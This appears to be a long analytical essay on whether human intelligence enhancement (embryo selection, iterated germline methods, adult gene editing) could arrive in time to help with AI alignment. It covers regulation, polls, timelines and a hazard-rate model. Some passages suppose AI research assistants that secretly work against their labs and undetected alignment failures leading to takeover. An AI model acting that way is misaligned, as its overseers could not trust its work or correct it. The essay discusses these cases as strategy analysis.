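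However, competition between countries doesn't guarantee that enhancement would stay legal and funded. Governments able to agree on a halt would have found a way to restrain their rivalry, and they could use it again to restrict enhancement if each feared the other's enhanced children. They may not do so, because those children would take decades to grow up and few leaders plan that far ahead.

Enhancement has one advantage here, because it needs only one capable country to allow it, while a halt on AI needs every capable country to comply. Suppose ten countries have the necessary science and each has an 80% chance of banning strong enhancement. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten ban it is only about 11%. If they all copy one another, it is 80%. A global halt on AI would make their decisions more alike by getting them used to making such rules together. A permissive country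 would also need good scientists and long-term care for the children. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who advises government agencies, fears "genome-editing tourism" to loosely regulated clinics, which would be poorly suited to supporting children until they become researchers.

### What the public says

La Nueva España's *¿Elegir embriones por su inteligencia?* (2026) reports on a survey by Edmond Awad and colleagues of 1,467 Americans and 623 people in China. Of the Americans, 61.4% said they would test embryos for the risk of two traits that aren't diseases, low cognitive ability and antisocial behaviour, compared with 66.7% for two medical conditions. Respondents then chose between two hypothetical embryos. A well-above-average risk of one of the non-medical traits cut an embryo's chance of selection by 34.1 percentage points in the United States and 41.1 in China. Dolan (2026), in *Public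 treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, notes that people draw a sharper line between disease and intelligence when they judge embryo testing in the abstract.

The respondents were avoiding a bad outcome, though, and nobody asked them to approve a programme to produce geniuses. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, only 19% of Americans said that changing a baby's genes to make it more intelligent was appropriate, while 72% said the same of changing them to treat a serious disease the baby would be born with. In Pew's 2021 survey, 56% thought widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be bad for society and 13% thought it would be good. People seem more willing to choose among embryos than to alter one, and more willing to do either privately than to accept its widespread use.

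Support for restricting AI is at least as broad. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to accept. Still, the poll and Pew's figures together suggest that a government could ban both strong AI and strong enhancement without offending most voters. A better poll would ask the same people about both bans, explain the argument that a halt needs enhancement, and check whether their answers change.

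In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as TsviBT, 2026) says that development will go slower if society is against it, "and plausibly should". He also expects a project that neglects ethics and public concerns to lose funding, talent and regulatory goodwill, and probably to fail.

A halt could also reduce funding. Technology investors pay for much of the commercial work, and some of their fortunes would shrink if AI stopped advancing. But some of the capital and talent that left AI might move into biology. Venture investment in American reproductive technology rose from $254 million in 2019 to $496 million in 2022, Minfin reports. Most of that went to making IVF cheaper and more reliable, and parents would keep paying for IVF under any halt.

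### What biologists would lose with their AI

A government that supported enhancement could still slow it unintentionally by restricting AI, because biologists increasingly use AI models trained on DNA or protein sequences. MIRI's draft treaty would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP. The protein model ESM3 took roughly that much, and the DNA model Evo 2 took about twice as much. Biologists could keep using both, but a larger successor would need the treaty's medical exemption.

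Biosecurity concerns could make the limits stricter for biology than for other fields, because a model that helps design medicines may also help design pathogens. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2's developers also kept viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Such limits would barely affect embryo selection, which depends on human genetic data. But they could hamper enhancement in adults, because gene therapies usually use modified viruses to carry genes into brain cells.

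Most of the AI models now used in fertility clinics are far too small to fall under any proposed cap. Those described in HFEA's *SCAAC meeting papers June 2026* (2026) track swimming sperm, judge their shape or predict which embryos have the right number of chromosomes. The Nucleus score, which drew on data from about 500,000 people, is limited more by access to genetic records than by chips. A cap could have more effect on gene editors, because better models might produce more accurate ones. NPR reports that Origin is testing some editors designed with the help of AI.

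The larger loss would be the general AI scientists that people might have built without a halt. As an invented example, an enhancement method might need three years of design and nine years of laboratory work, animal tests and trials. AI that cut the design stage to a quarter would save a little over two years. If it also halved the other nine, the total saving would be nearly seven years, and the halt would have to last that much longer to make up for losing it. The delay would be a smaller share of the total time for germline enhancement, because AI can't make the children grow up faster. It would matter most for enhancing adults, which is appealing because it might be quick.

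An exemption for narrow biological models would recover part of the saving at little risk. Inspectors can tell a model trained on protein sequences from one trained on human writing, and a protein model has no obvious way to learn to do AI research. It would still be hard to decide whether to exempt general scientific assistants.

### When enhancement is banned and AI is not

The world of late 2026 is close to the reverse of the third failure world. AI companies keep building more capable models under mostly voluntary restraint, Trump has refused to slow them down, and the House has voted to keep the FDA from considering heritable editing. People who reject enhancement on ethical grounds needn't find this inconsistent, because if it is wrong to design a child for a purpose, it is wrong whatever governments do about AI.

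As long as AI advances at its present speed, bans on creating gene-edited children do little to weaken the hedge, because those children would probably grow up too late to help anyway. A ban on enhancing adults would do more damage, since only that route has any chance of producing enhanced researchers within a few years, but it is also the route governments restrict least.

The bans would do damage if they were still in place when a halt began. The American rider has lasted more than a decade, through governments of both parties, and a halt wouldn't repeal it. Each year Congress took to act would use up a year of the halt. The research would also start from further behind, because fewer scientists enter a field whose results have no legal use. Repeal would become much harder if impatient companies went abroad in the meantime and harmed a child. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge already worries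 that Origin could make a mistake that would "set back the field".

In the invented example that opened the case for the hedge, a halt tripled the hedge's chance of success, from 0.9% to 2.7%, assuming the law allowed enhancement. If the chance that some capable country permits a strong enough method in time is only one in three, the 2.7% drops back to 0.9%. On those numbers, changing the law on enhancement matters as much to the hedge as the halt does.

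## How long it takes to get enhanced researchers

Even in a country that allowed every kind of enhancement, a funder who paid for it today would wait a long time for the first enhanced researcher. Scientists have to invent the method and show that it is safe, and enough people have to want it. Enhanced children have to grow up, and enhanced people of any age then have to learn the field and do the research. The lag between funding a method and the first useful work differs a great deal between methods.

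The ranges below are rough and given in years from the end of 2026. Nobody has good data on how long it would take to invent and test strong germline methods or adult gene editing, so those entries are guesses meant to cover what both optimists and sceptics expect.

| Stage | Embryo selection | Strong germline methods | Adult gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing the method | 0 | 5–20 | 5–25, if it works at all |
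| Proving it safe | 0 (already on sale) | 3–10 | 5–10 |
| Uptake, including pregnancy | 1 | 1–5 | 1–2 |
| Growing up and training | 15–25 | 15–25 | 1–3 |
| Total lag | 16–26 | 24–60 | 12–40 |
| First useful research | 2042–2052 | 2050–2086 | 2038–2066 |

Once there are enhanced researchers, they still have to solve alignment, which MIRI expects to take them years or decades. Einstein was already a physicist when he had his first idea about gravity, and he needed eight years to get from there to general relativity.

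Childhood is the longest unavoidable stage of the germline route. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years between birth and real research, noting that John von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. Critics say 20 to 25 years. Von Neumann is a fair example, since the plan is to produce people like him, but the young do unusually well in mathematics, where anyone competent can check their proofs. Alignment needs people whose judgement others will trust on questions that nobody can check, and a brilliant 19-year-old would have trouble earning that trust. The first good ideas seem plausible within 15 to 20 years of birth, and a group that could run a research programme within 20 to 25.

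### Choosing among embryos

Companies already sell embryo selection. According to Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016, later updated), the first child selected as an embryo using genetic scores for several traits was born in mid-2020. That child could be doing research by about 2040.

The average gain is easy to work out:

expected gain in IQ points = *m*(*n*) × *r* × 15 / √2

Here *m*(*n*) is the expected highest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve, in standard deviations above the average (1.54 for ten draws). The correlation between the score and IQ is *r*, which runs from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. Multiplying by 15, the standard deviation of IQ, converts the result to IQ points. Dividing by √2 accounts for the embryos being siblings. The genetic variance among siblings is only about half that of the population, and halving the variance divides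 the standard deviation by √2.

For ten embryos and a correlation of 0.3, this gives:

1.54 × 0.3 × 15 / 1.41 ≈ 4.9

The parents can therefore expect a child about 5 points above the average of their ten embryos.

Much of the disagreement about company claims is about the value of *r*. Nucleus claims a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos, which would require a correlation of about 0.43. The 2019 study in *Cell* estimated a gain of 3 points, which requires only 0.18. *How to Make Superbabies* (Denecke and Korpan, 2025), which favours far stronger methods, gives about 6 points for ten embryos and 10.5 for a hundred, implying a correlation of just under 0.4.

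A polygenic score can correlate with IQ partly because it reflects family wealth. That part of the correlation doesn't help parents choose between two embryos that would grow up in the same home. Companies can measure the rest by testing their scores on siblings, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also starts from accuracy within families, and concludes that selection is of limited use for traits that vary continuously, as IQ does. Similarly, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* reported in September 2026 that embryos usually differed only modestly in their scores for breast cancer risk.

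Ten embryos is also an optimistic assumption. Branwen puts the median at around five, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. He estimated that picking the top embryo of ten, using the best score available in 2016, would gain about 3 points. When he modelled the losses in two real groups of IVF patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one and 0.68 in the other. Most parents also don't just take the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, for reasons that Jonathan Anomaly of the screening company Herasight discusses in *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?* Any weight they give to health or personality reduces the gain.

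None of this comes close to producing the researchers beyond Einstein's level that *If Anyone Builds It* calls for. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, or 105 IQ points above average. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance.

A gain of 5 IQ points produces more very able people. On a bell curve, about three people in 100,000 have an IQ above 160. If 100,000 couples of average ability each had a child whose IQ was raised by 5 points, about twelve of the children would be above 160 rather than three. But the same curve implies that about 260,000 people alive today are already above 160, so nine more in the 2040s would make no difference.

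Making more embryos doesn't help much, because the best of a large group is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one. With a correlation of 0.3, choosing the best of 100 embryos gains 8 points, and choosing the best of 1,000 gains 10. To gain 100 points in one round of selection, a couple would need more embryos than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Methods strong enough to matter

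Embryo selection becomes powerful when each round starts from the best embryos of the last. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into stem cells, and those into eggs and sperm. It would combine these to make new embryos, choose the best, and start again. Only the last round would lead to a pregnancy, so many generations of selection could take much less time than one childhood. Branwen thinks a dozen generations might take about a year.

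Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos once would gain 11.5 IQ points. Five rounds of selection would gain less than 65 points and ten rounds less than 130, because of diminishing returns.

These figures depend on a very good predictor. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that one couple's embryos would differ in predicted IQ with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. If predicted and actual IQ have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 3.2 points. Scaling down their ten-round limit of 130 points in proportion gives about 55. Benson-Tilsen gets a similar figure another way. He expects his preferred methods to raise a genome's score by ten standard deviations and, with today's scores, to raise IQ by about a third as many, or 50 points. Both calculations assume that the effects of genes keep adding up far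 beyond the normal range, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

If they do, a gain of 50 points would put many more people at the very top. About one person in a billion, or roughly eight people alive today, is at least six standard deviations above the mean. Among 10,000 children whose average was 50 points higher, about 38 would reach that level, assuming they varied as much as other people do. Only one or two would reach seven standard deviations, the level Benson-Tilsen is aiming for. He would need better scores, exceptional parents or many more children to get the large numbers he wants.

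Laboratories might get such gains in other ways. Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025) describes the main candidates, including:

- Iterated meiotic selection, which would work on cells in a dish instead of embryos. Meiosis is the division that shuffles a person's chromosomes into eggs and sperm. A laboratory would trigger it, pick the cells with the best combinations, fuse them and repeat.
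- Chromosome selection, which would assemble a genome from the best whole chromosomes available, possibly from several donors.
- Repeated editing, which would use CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at chosen places, to alter a stem cell at many sites over many rounds.

Editing is the most developed of these, because companies already make small numbers of edits reliably. But an editor has to know which variants cause higher IQ. Selection only requires knowing which stretches of DNA go with higher IQ, because it passes on large stretches that have already worked in living people. Editing also creates combinations of variants that may never have occurred naturally. Anomaly, whose company sells embryo selection, told SynBioBeta in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

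According to Benson-Tilsen, making a cell with the right genome is easier than giving it the right chemical marks, which help decide which genes are active. Eggs and sperm have a special pattern of these marks, and an embryo with the wrong pattern may not develop into a healthy baby. Nobody can yet reliably give an engineered human cell the right pattern. Chromosome selection might largely avoid this problem, since chromosomes taken from natural eggs or sperm already have the right marks, but nobody knows how to move whole chromosomes without damaging them.

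Forecasts of how long the invention stage will take vary widely. Benson-Tilsen thinks strong methods are plausibly feasible within two decades, with much less effort than a Manhattan Project. He isn't a biologist, and he warns that he has noticed a "layman's optimism" in himself. Branwen is more pessimistic about iterated embryo selection, which he says may not be feasible for decades. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a median forecast of 2033 from the forecasting site Metaculus for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. Such a birth would remove the main obstacle to iterated selection, but the cells would still have to go through a dozen rounds without accumulating damage. Stem cells pick up mutations as they divide in a dish, and the ones that grow best there are sometimes on their way to becoming cancerous.

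Safety testing would be slow too. Benson-Tilsen wants a primate centre to check that these methods produce healthy offspring. He thinks there is no need to wait to see whether the intelligence genes work, because billions of living people already carry them in natural combinations. That argument is good for each gene separately but weaker for a child who carries more of them than anyone has before. A careful programme might watch its first few children until school age before starting thousands more, which would add five years to the lag for everyone else.

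Branwen guesses that the first products of iterated selection would cost between $1 million and $100 million to develop, so a programme might reuse a few sets of embryos. These would not be closely related to the couples who raise them, and many couples would refuse them. Nobody can assign the children to a profession, either. If one in fifty of the 10,000 children went into alignment, the field would gain 200 people, of whom fewer than one, on average, would be six standard deviations above the mean.

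### Whether adults would be faster

Enhancing adults avoids the wait for children to grow up, and an enhanced adult could already be an alignment researcher. A smaller gain might also be enough, since adding 30 IQ points to someone at the top of the field could produce the kind of person the plan needs. But these volunteers would be risking their brains, and the field can't easily replace researchers of that caliber.

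*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (Denecke and Korpan, 2023) makes the best-known case for speed. It starts from estimates that between 10,000 and 24,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each by about 0.2 IQ points on average. Doctors would inject the blood with tiny bubbles of fat, like those in the Pfizer and Moderna COVID vaccines, carrying instructions for making a gene editor. A molecule on the surface would help the bubbles cross the barrier that keeps most substances out of the brain. Doctors would repeat the treatment, perhaps making a hundred edits each time. Denecke and Korpan found no fundamental obstacle to this plan, and researchers have already shown that many of its parts work separately.

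They discount the benefit heavily compared with perfect edits in an embryo:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

They expect half of the edits to succeed in an average brain cell, and half of a variant's effect to remain in an adult, since some genes matter only while the brain is developing. Gene editors can reach about 90% of the variants, and 98% are in DNA that doesn't code for proteins, where mistakes are less dangerous. They expect to keep 95% of the benefit after unintended changes.

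With the data available in 2023, perfect edits to an embryo would have raised IQ by at most about 30 points, so an adult would have gained about 6. But with genetic data and test scores from three million people, Denecke and Korpan calculate that 2,500 edits could raise an adult's IQ by more than 100 points. The most simultaneous edits they found at different places in one human cell was 31, made with one type of editor in cells that are unusually easy to edit. They gave themselves a 10% chance of having something ready for human testing within five years, by the end of 2028.

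Their second 0.5 is the most doubtful number. A sceptical reviewer of the essay thinks that perhaps 1% to 20% of the effect remains after the brain has developed, which would reduce the 100 points to between 2 and 40. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. Writing as TsviBT, he says he wants better evidence on how large the gains could be.

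The testing would also take longer than five years. Denecke and Korpan would begin with cultured cells, then move to mice, and then to cows, whose milk yield is easy to predict from their genes, perhaps testing chimpanzees at the same time. Patients with a serious brain disease would come next, and healthy volunteers last. At two years each, these five steps would take a decade even if nothing failed. A commenter on *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing* thought that proving the idea in mice alone would take 10 to 20 years, because getting gene editors into a living brain at scale was so hard.

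Benson-Tilsen works on the germline route partly because he doubts that enhancing adults would be quicker. Researchers can study huge numbers of living people to learn which genes go with intelligence, but they have no similar data on changes to adult brains. If they treat a volunteer and test her a year later, they get one data point, and she may have improved only because she has taken the test before. Animal experiments can show whether a treatment is safe, but nobody knows how to measure intelligence in animals in a way that carries over to people. A researcher who needed ten experiments on volunteers, each guiding the next, could easily spend twenty years on them.

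Biology is another obstacle. An adult brain has pruned many of its connections and made others harder to change, so it can't reorganise itself as a child's can. The skull, the blood–brain barrier and the immune system all make it harder to deliver treatments to the brain. Even a treatment that worked might take months or years to show results, because the person would have to develop new ways of thinking to benefit from it.

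Other methods of enhancing adults have similar problems. Benson-Tilsen estimates that brain implants would need more than a million connections to improve problem-solving much, and that existing ones have fewer than 10,000. Each tenfold increase could take several years of research, and today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record from. Surgeons might instead transplant 100 million or more new neurons, but nobody yet knows how to grow good ones or make them connect usefully.

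Benson-Tilsen would be glad to be wrong about adult enhancement, and says he would probably leave his own work to join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The two sides therefore agree that adult enhancement could be faster with enough money, and disagree mainly about whether it would work well enough to justify the spending. Denecke and Korpan have the better argument about the minimum lag, because nothing on the adult route inherently takes as long as raising a child. But Benson-Tilsen's expectations are better supported, because strong germline methods have a known route to large gains and adult methods don't.

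### Which stages AI could shorten

AI would help most with invention. It could design more accurate gene editors, suggest molecules that carry them into brain cells, and sort through thousands of possible ways to turn a stem cell into an egg. It could speed up testing less, because researchers checking whether a treatment causes tumours have to wait while mice live long enough to develop them. Children would still take as long to grow up, although a good AI tutor might shorten a gifted teenager's training by a year or two.

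If AI halved the time needed to invent and test each method, the lag would fall from 24–60 years to 20–45 for strong germline methods and from 12–40 years to about 7–23 for adult editing. The lag for embryo selection would stay at 16–26 years.

Another bottleneck is the shortage of genetic data paired with intelligence scores. Denecke and Korpan say that researchers had intelligence scores for only about 130,000 people whose genes they had read, compared with over three million for years of education, because academics and government funders avoid studying the genetics of intelligence directly. A consumer DNA company could ask its customers to take an IQ test or submit their exam scores. This would require willing customers and take a few years, and AI can't generate the missing scores.

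AI could also speed up the enhanced researchers' own work, provided they could trust it. With good AI assistants for experiments, work that would have taken one of them twenty years might take five. If AI development were halted, neither they nor the biologists developing enhancement would get much better AI, so the longer estimates would be safer to plan around.

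## Whether the failure would leave enough time

A forty-year lag is acceptable if dangerous AI is sixty years away, but far too long if it is five years away. Nobody knows how far away it is, so it helps to use a hazard rate, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in a given year if it hasn't already done so. At a constant hazard rate of, say, 5%, there is about a 50% chance of catastrophe within fourteen years and about a 13% chance of avoiding one for forty years.

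In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen used a hazard rate to estimate the benefit of having an enhancement method a few years earlier. The result depends heavily on the rate. Evaluating enhancement as a hedge also requires the rate after AI-assisted alignment has failed, which could be very different from the rate before anyone knew of the failure.

### Ten stages of research against the clock

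Benson-Tilsen's model starts in year *s*, when scientists have a working enhancement method. For the next twenty years, the enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment. They then have to complete ten research stages in sequence, each of which takes two years on average. They succeed if they finish the last stage before the catastrophe.

If the hazard rate is *h*, the world has a (1 − *h*)ˢ⁺²⁰ chance of surviving the *s* + 20 years before the research can begin.

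The research itself takes more working out, because the stages vary in length. During each stage, either the researchers finish it, at an average rate of 0.5 per year, or catastrophe comes first, at a rate of λ = −ln(1 − *h*) per year. (λ is *h* converted into a continuous rate, and the two are nearly equal when they are small.) When two random events each have a constant rate, the chance that one comes first is its own rate divided by the sum of both. The chance of finishing a stage in time is therefore

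0.5 / (0.5 + λ) = 1 / (1 + 2λ)

and the researchers have to manage this ten times in a row, which gives

P(finish in time) = (1 − *h*)ˢ⁺²⁰ × (1 + 2λ)⁻¹⁰

At a hazard rate of 5%, the chance of getting through one stage is 0.907, and the chance for all ten is 0.377. If the method arrives in year 5, the world has a 0.277 chance of surviving until the research starts, so the chance of finishing in time is 0.277 × 0.377, or 10.4%. If the method arrives in year 10, the chance of finishing in time is 8.1%. Having the method five years earlier lowers the risk by 0.0236, which matches Benson-Tilsen's figure of 0.023 apart from rounding.

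The same formula gives these results for other hazard rates:

| Yearly hazard rate | Chance of finishing, method in year 5 | Chance of finishing, method in year 10 | Gain from the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.009% | 0.003% | 0.00006 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.004 |
| 5% | 10.4% | 8.1% | 0.024 |
| 2% | 40.6% | 36.7% | 0.039 |
| 1% | 63.7% | 60.6% | 0.031 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Finishing five years earlier helps most when the yearly chance of catastrophe is about one in 47, or a little over 2%. The researchers finish in about year 45 or year 50 on average, depending on when the method arrives, and the earlier date only helps if the catastrophe would have come between the two. The chance of that is highest at this hazard. At 20% a year, the catastrophe would almost certainly have come long before year 45, and with no hazard it would never come, so the researchers could take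 as long as they liked.

The gain from having the method sooner is different from the value of having it at all. Saving five years matters less at a hazard rate of 1% than at 2%, but the whole plan is much more likely to succeed at the lower rate.

Year 5 is also optimistic. Rough estimates suggest that inventing a strong germline method and showing that it is safe would take 8 to 30 years. Across that range, the chance of finishing falls from 9% to 3% at a hazard rate of 5%, and from 62% to 50% at a rate of 1%.

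The research stages are a large part of the problem, and a faster enhancement method wouldn't shorten them. Even if enhanced adults could start work today, they would have a 38% chance of finishing in time at a hazard rate of 5%, and only 2.5% at a rate of 20%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely within a few years therefore can't expect the plan to work just because it enhances adults instead of waiting for children to grow up, unless those adults would need far less than twenty years to solve alignment.

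### Why a small chance of a halt matters so much

Few people would bet on a single hazard rate, because governments may or may not halt AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a lasting halt, under which the hazard rate is 1% because somebody might still cheat, and a 90% chance of no halt and a hazard rate of 20%. Having the method in year 5 instead of year 10 then lowers the risk by

0.1 × 0.0312 + 0.9 × 0.00006 ≈ 0.0032

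The worlds with a halt account for 98% of that gain, even though their probability is only 10%. A funder could easily miss this by averaging the two hazard rates first, because at the average rate of 18.1% the formula gives a gain of only 0.00015, about a twentieth of the right answer.

A halt could also end. Suppose it lasts twenty years from today, with a hazard rate of 1%, and that the rate then jumps to 20%. Even if the method were ready in year 5, the first enhanced children would be about fourteen when the halt ended, and none of them would have begun the research. In this case the five years are worth 0.0045, a seventh as much as under a lasting halt.

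A forty-year halt gives a very different result, because it would end at about the time when the researchers were finishing:

| Length of halt | Chance of finishing, method in year 5 | Chance of finishing, method in year 10 | Gain from the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0.009% | 0.003% | 0.00006 |
| 20 years | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0045 |
| 40 years | 32% | 15% | 0.18 |
| No end | 64% | 61% | 0.031 |

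Under a forty-year halt, having the method five years earlier more than doubles the chance of success, because a five-year delay exposes researchers to a hazard rate of 20% for five more years. People who expect a long but temporary halt therefore have the most reason to hurry, and the history of arms control suggests that a halt would be of this kind.

In his *FAQ* (2026) on whether AI is coming too soon for germline enhancement to help, Benson-Tilsen says that if the world has only one long-term way out, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer. This follows from the formula, since removing a year of waiting and removing a year of hazard both divide the chance of success by (1 − *h*). If other ways out might also work, a longer pause is worth more, because it would help everyone working on them, including ordinary alignment researchers, while an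 earlier enhancement method would help only enhancement.

### What the model takes for granted

Benson-Tilsen chose his assumptions to keep the sums easy and warns that they aren't necessarily realistic. He assumes that the enhanced researchers will always succeed if they have enough time, and that catastrophe is certain unless they succeed. His numbers imply a 93% chance that they solve alignment within fifty years of the method's arrival, which he calls "arguably optimistic" but not crazy. He says readers should scale the results down for the chance that the researchers never find a solution and the chance that catastrophe wouldn't happen even without one.

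In the invented example that introduced the five links of the hedge, the four links other than time multiply to 0.03. Scaling by that factor reduces the gain from having the method five years sooner from 0.0236 to 0.0007, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. A gain that small may still matter a great deal if the catastrophe is human extinction, but people are likely to quote the much larger unscaled figure.

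We can also use the model to check the remaining link, the chance that enough time is left, which the invented example put at 0.3 without a halt and 0.9 with one. If the method arrives in year 5, a chance of 0.3 requires a hazard rate of about 2.7%. A chance of 0.9 requires about 0.2%, which means the halt would have to hold for decades with only a one in five hundred chance of failing each year. At a hazard rate of 1%, the chance that enough time is left is 0.64, so even a fairly good halt roughly doubles it instead of tripling it.

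Benson-Tilsen's third assumption is that the date of the catastrophe doesn't depend on how the plan is going. He has since given a reason to doubt this. Many people say they want very capable AI because it would bring abundance, and in the *FAQ* he suggests that a credible plan to get the same benefits from smarter humans would make the risk harder to justify. Progress on enhancement would then lower the hazard rate. He presumes the effect isn't very large, since many people who build AI want money or status and would find another excuse.

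Fast AI progress would also speed up biology, so the method might arrive soonest in the scenarios with the least time, but this would help little. Even if AI produced a perfect germline method today, the children would still have to grow up and do the research. At a hazard rate of 20% a year, the chance of their finishing in time would be about 0.03%.

### What each kind of failure says about the time left

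The same facts about AI often determine both whether AI-assisted alignment fails and how quickly AI advances. The third assumption treats the two as unrelated, which is its most damaging flaw for a hedge.

If laboratories have assistants that can do expert alignment research but are secretly working against them, AI must already be very capable, and the assistants can probably also do research on making it more capable. Suppose a funder began with even odds between a hazard rate of 2% (the slow world) and one of 20% (the fast world). She then learns that such assistants exist, which she judges four times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. Her probability for the fast world rises from 50% to 80%, and the value to her of having the method five years sooner falls from 0.020 to 0.008. It would fall less if the deception were discovered while the assistants were still too weak to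 be dangerous.

The outlook is better if AI turns out to be weak at conceptual work and people need new concepts to build more capable AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks they do. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he compares the missing work to natural philosophy. He expects it to take a series of significant ideas about intelligence, many of which have to come in order, so adding researchers or chips can hardly speed them up. If he is right, AI too weak to help with the hardest part of alignment is also too weak to remove the main obstacle to superintelligence. The funder's odds would then shift towards the slow world, and if they reached 80 to 20, the value of the five years would rise to 0.031.

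The alignment researcher Abram Demski disputed this with him in 2025, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* He argued that people trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like, but may not get another chance after the first serious mistake in making a superintelligence safe. An AI that has a thousand mediocre ideas and tests them all might therefore make good progress on capabilities and almost none on alignment. It wouldn't need to overcome all its weaknesses first, because an AI good enough to speed up AI research could help to fix the rest. The two experiments with Claude Opus 4.8 fit Demski's view better. Capability research has plenty of scores to raise, and the model did well when it had a score to raise but badly when it had to decide what its results meant.

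A commenter on the *FAQ* describes an intermediate possibility, in which the hazard rate stays moderate for some time after AI has taken over most AI research. The commenter expects that in about five years language models will learn to build their successors automatically, by writing their own training tasks. But they would learn only as fast as somebody could train new models, and might need many more years to find a quicker way. Benson-Tilsen found parts of this plausible but replied that such a system would be only half artificial, and that a fully artificial one would improve much faster.

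When the AI plan fails because governments halt AI, the time left is however long the halt lasts. Either of the other failures could also lead to a halt, but only if governments notice it, since one worried laboratory can't hold back the others. On the earlier numbers, the value of speed is almost proportional to the chance of a lasting halt. If a public failure raised that chance from 10% to 30%, having the method five years sooner would be worth 0.0094 instead of 0.0032. This is the main reason a funder shouldn't simply apply a general forecast of AI progress to the hedge.

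An undetected failure leaves no time. The laboratory believes its systems are safe, so it keeps building more capable ones, and nobody sees a reason to delay the next. If a halt is already in force, governments might lift it early because alignment appears to be solved. The enhanced researchers could cause an undetected failure themselves. In Benson-Tilsen's model, the race is over when they finish the tenth stage, but if they finish with the wrong answer and persuade everyone that it is right, they bring the catastrophe forward.

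Enhanced researchers who were already at work might catch somebody else's error. Rough estimates of the lag put this no earlier than 2038 for adult gene editing and 2050 for strong germline methods, so AI progress would have to have been slow or halted for other reasons. Otherwise, the hedge does not help with undetected failures, so if half of all failures go undetected, its value is halved. Raising the chance of noticing a failure from 0.5 to 0.6 would make the hedge 20% more likely to work, whereas under a lasting halt, having the method in year 5 instead of year 10 would make it only 5% more likely to work.

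### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The earliest forecasts put the critical moment in 2027. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of them work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, they also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

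These forecasts estimate when AI will automate research, not how likely a catastrophe is in a given year. But if AI-assisted alignment has failed, a company that automates its research has no safe way to use the result, and catastrophe may soon follow. In that case, the first enhanced researchers would arrive more than a decade too late.

Most of this pessimism is recent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts, held with somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving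 about twice as fast as before. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team hadn't expected a large acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

A median that moves three years because of one report might move back after another, so it doesn't warrant much confidence. But most of the surprises of 2026 were in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts and Todd had underestimated it too. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected in six months usually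 took between six and eighteen.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the fast forecasters are measuring the wrong thing. Benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a program can mark, he says, and data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work. The length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But he uses little data from Anthropic, where METR measured the acceleration, and which hasn't published anything as detailed. Naam and METR could both be right, since agents that can't finish long tasks alone might still make a company's researchers much faster.

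Even if Naam is right, the hedge gains little unless AI progress is decades slower. If the superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2032 instead of 2027, the first children from strong germline methods would probably not have been born yet.

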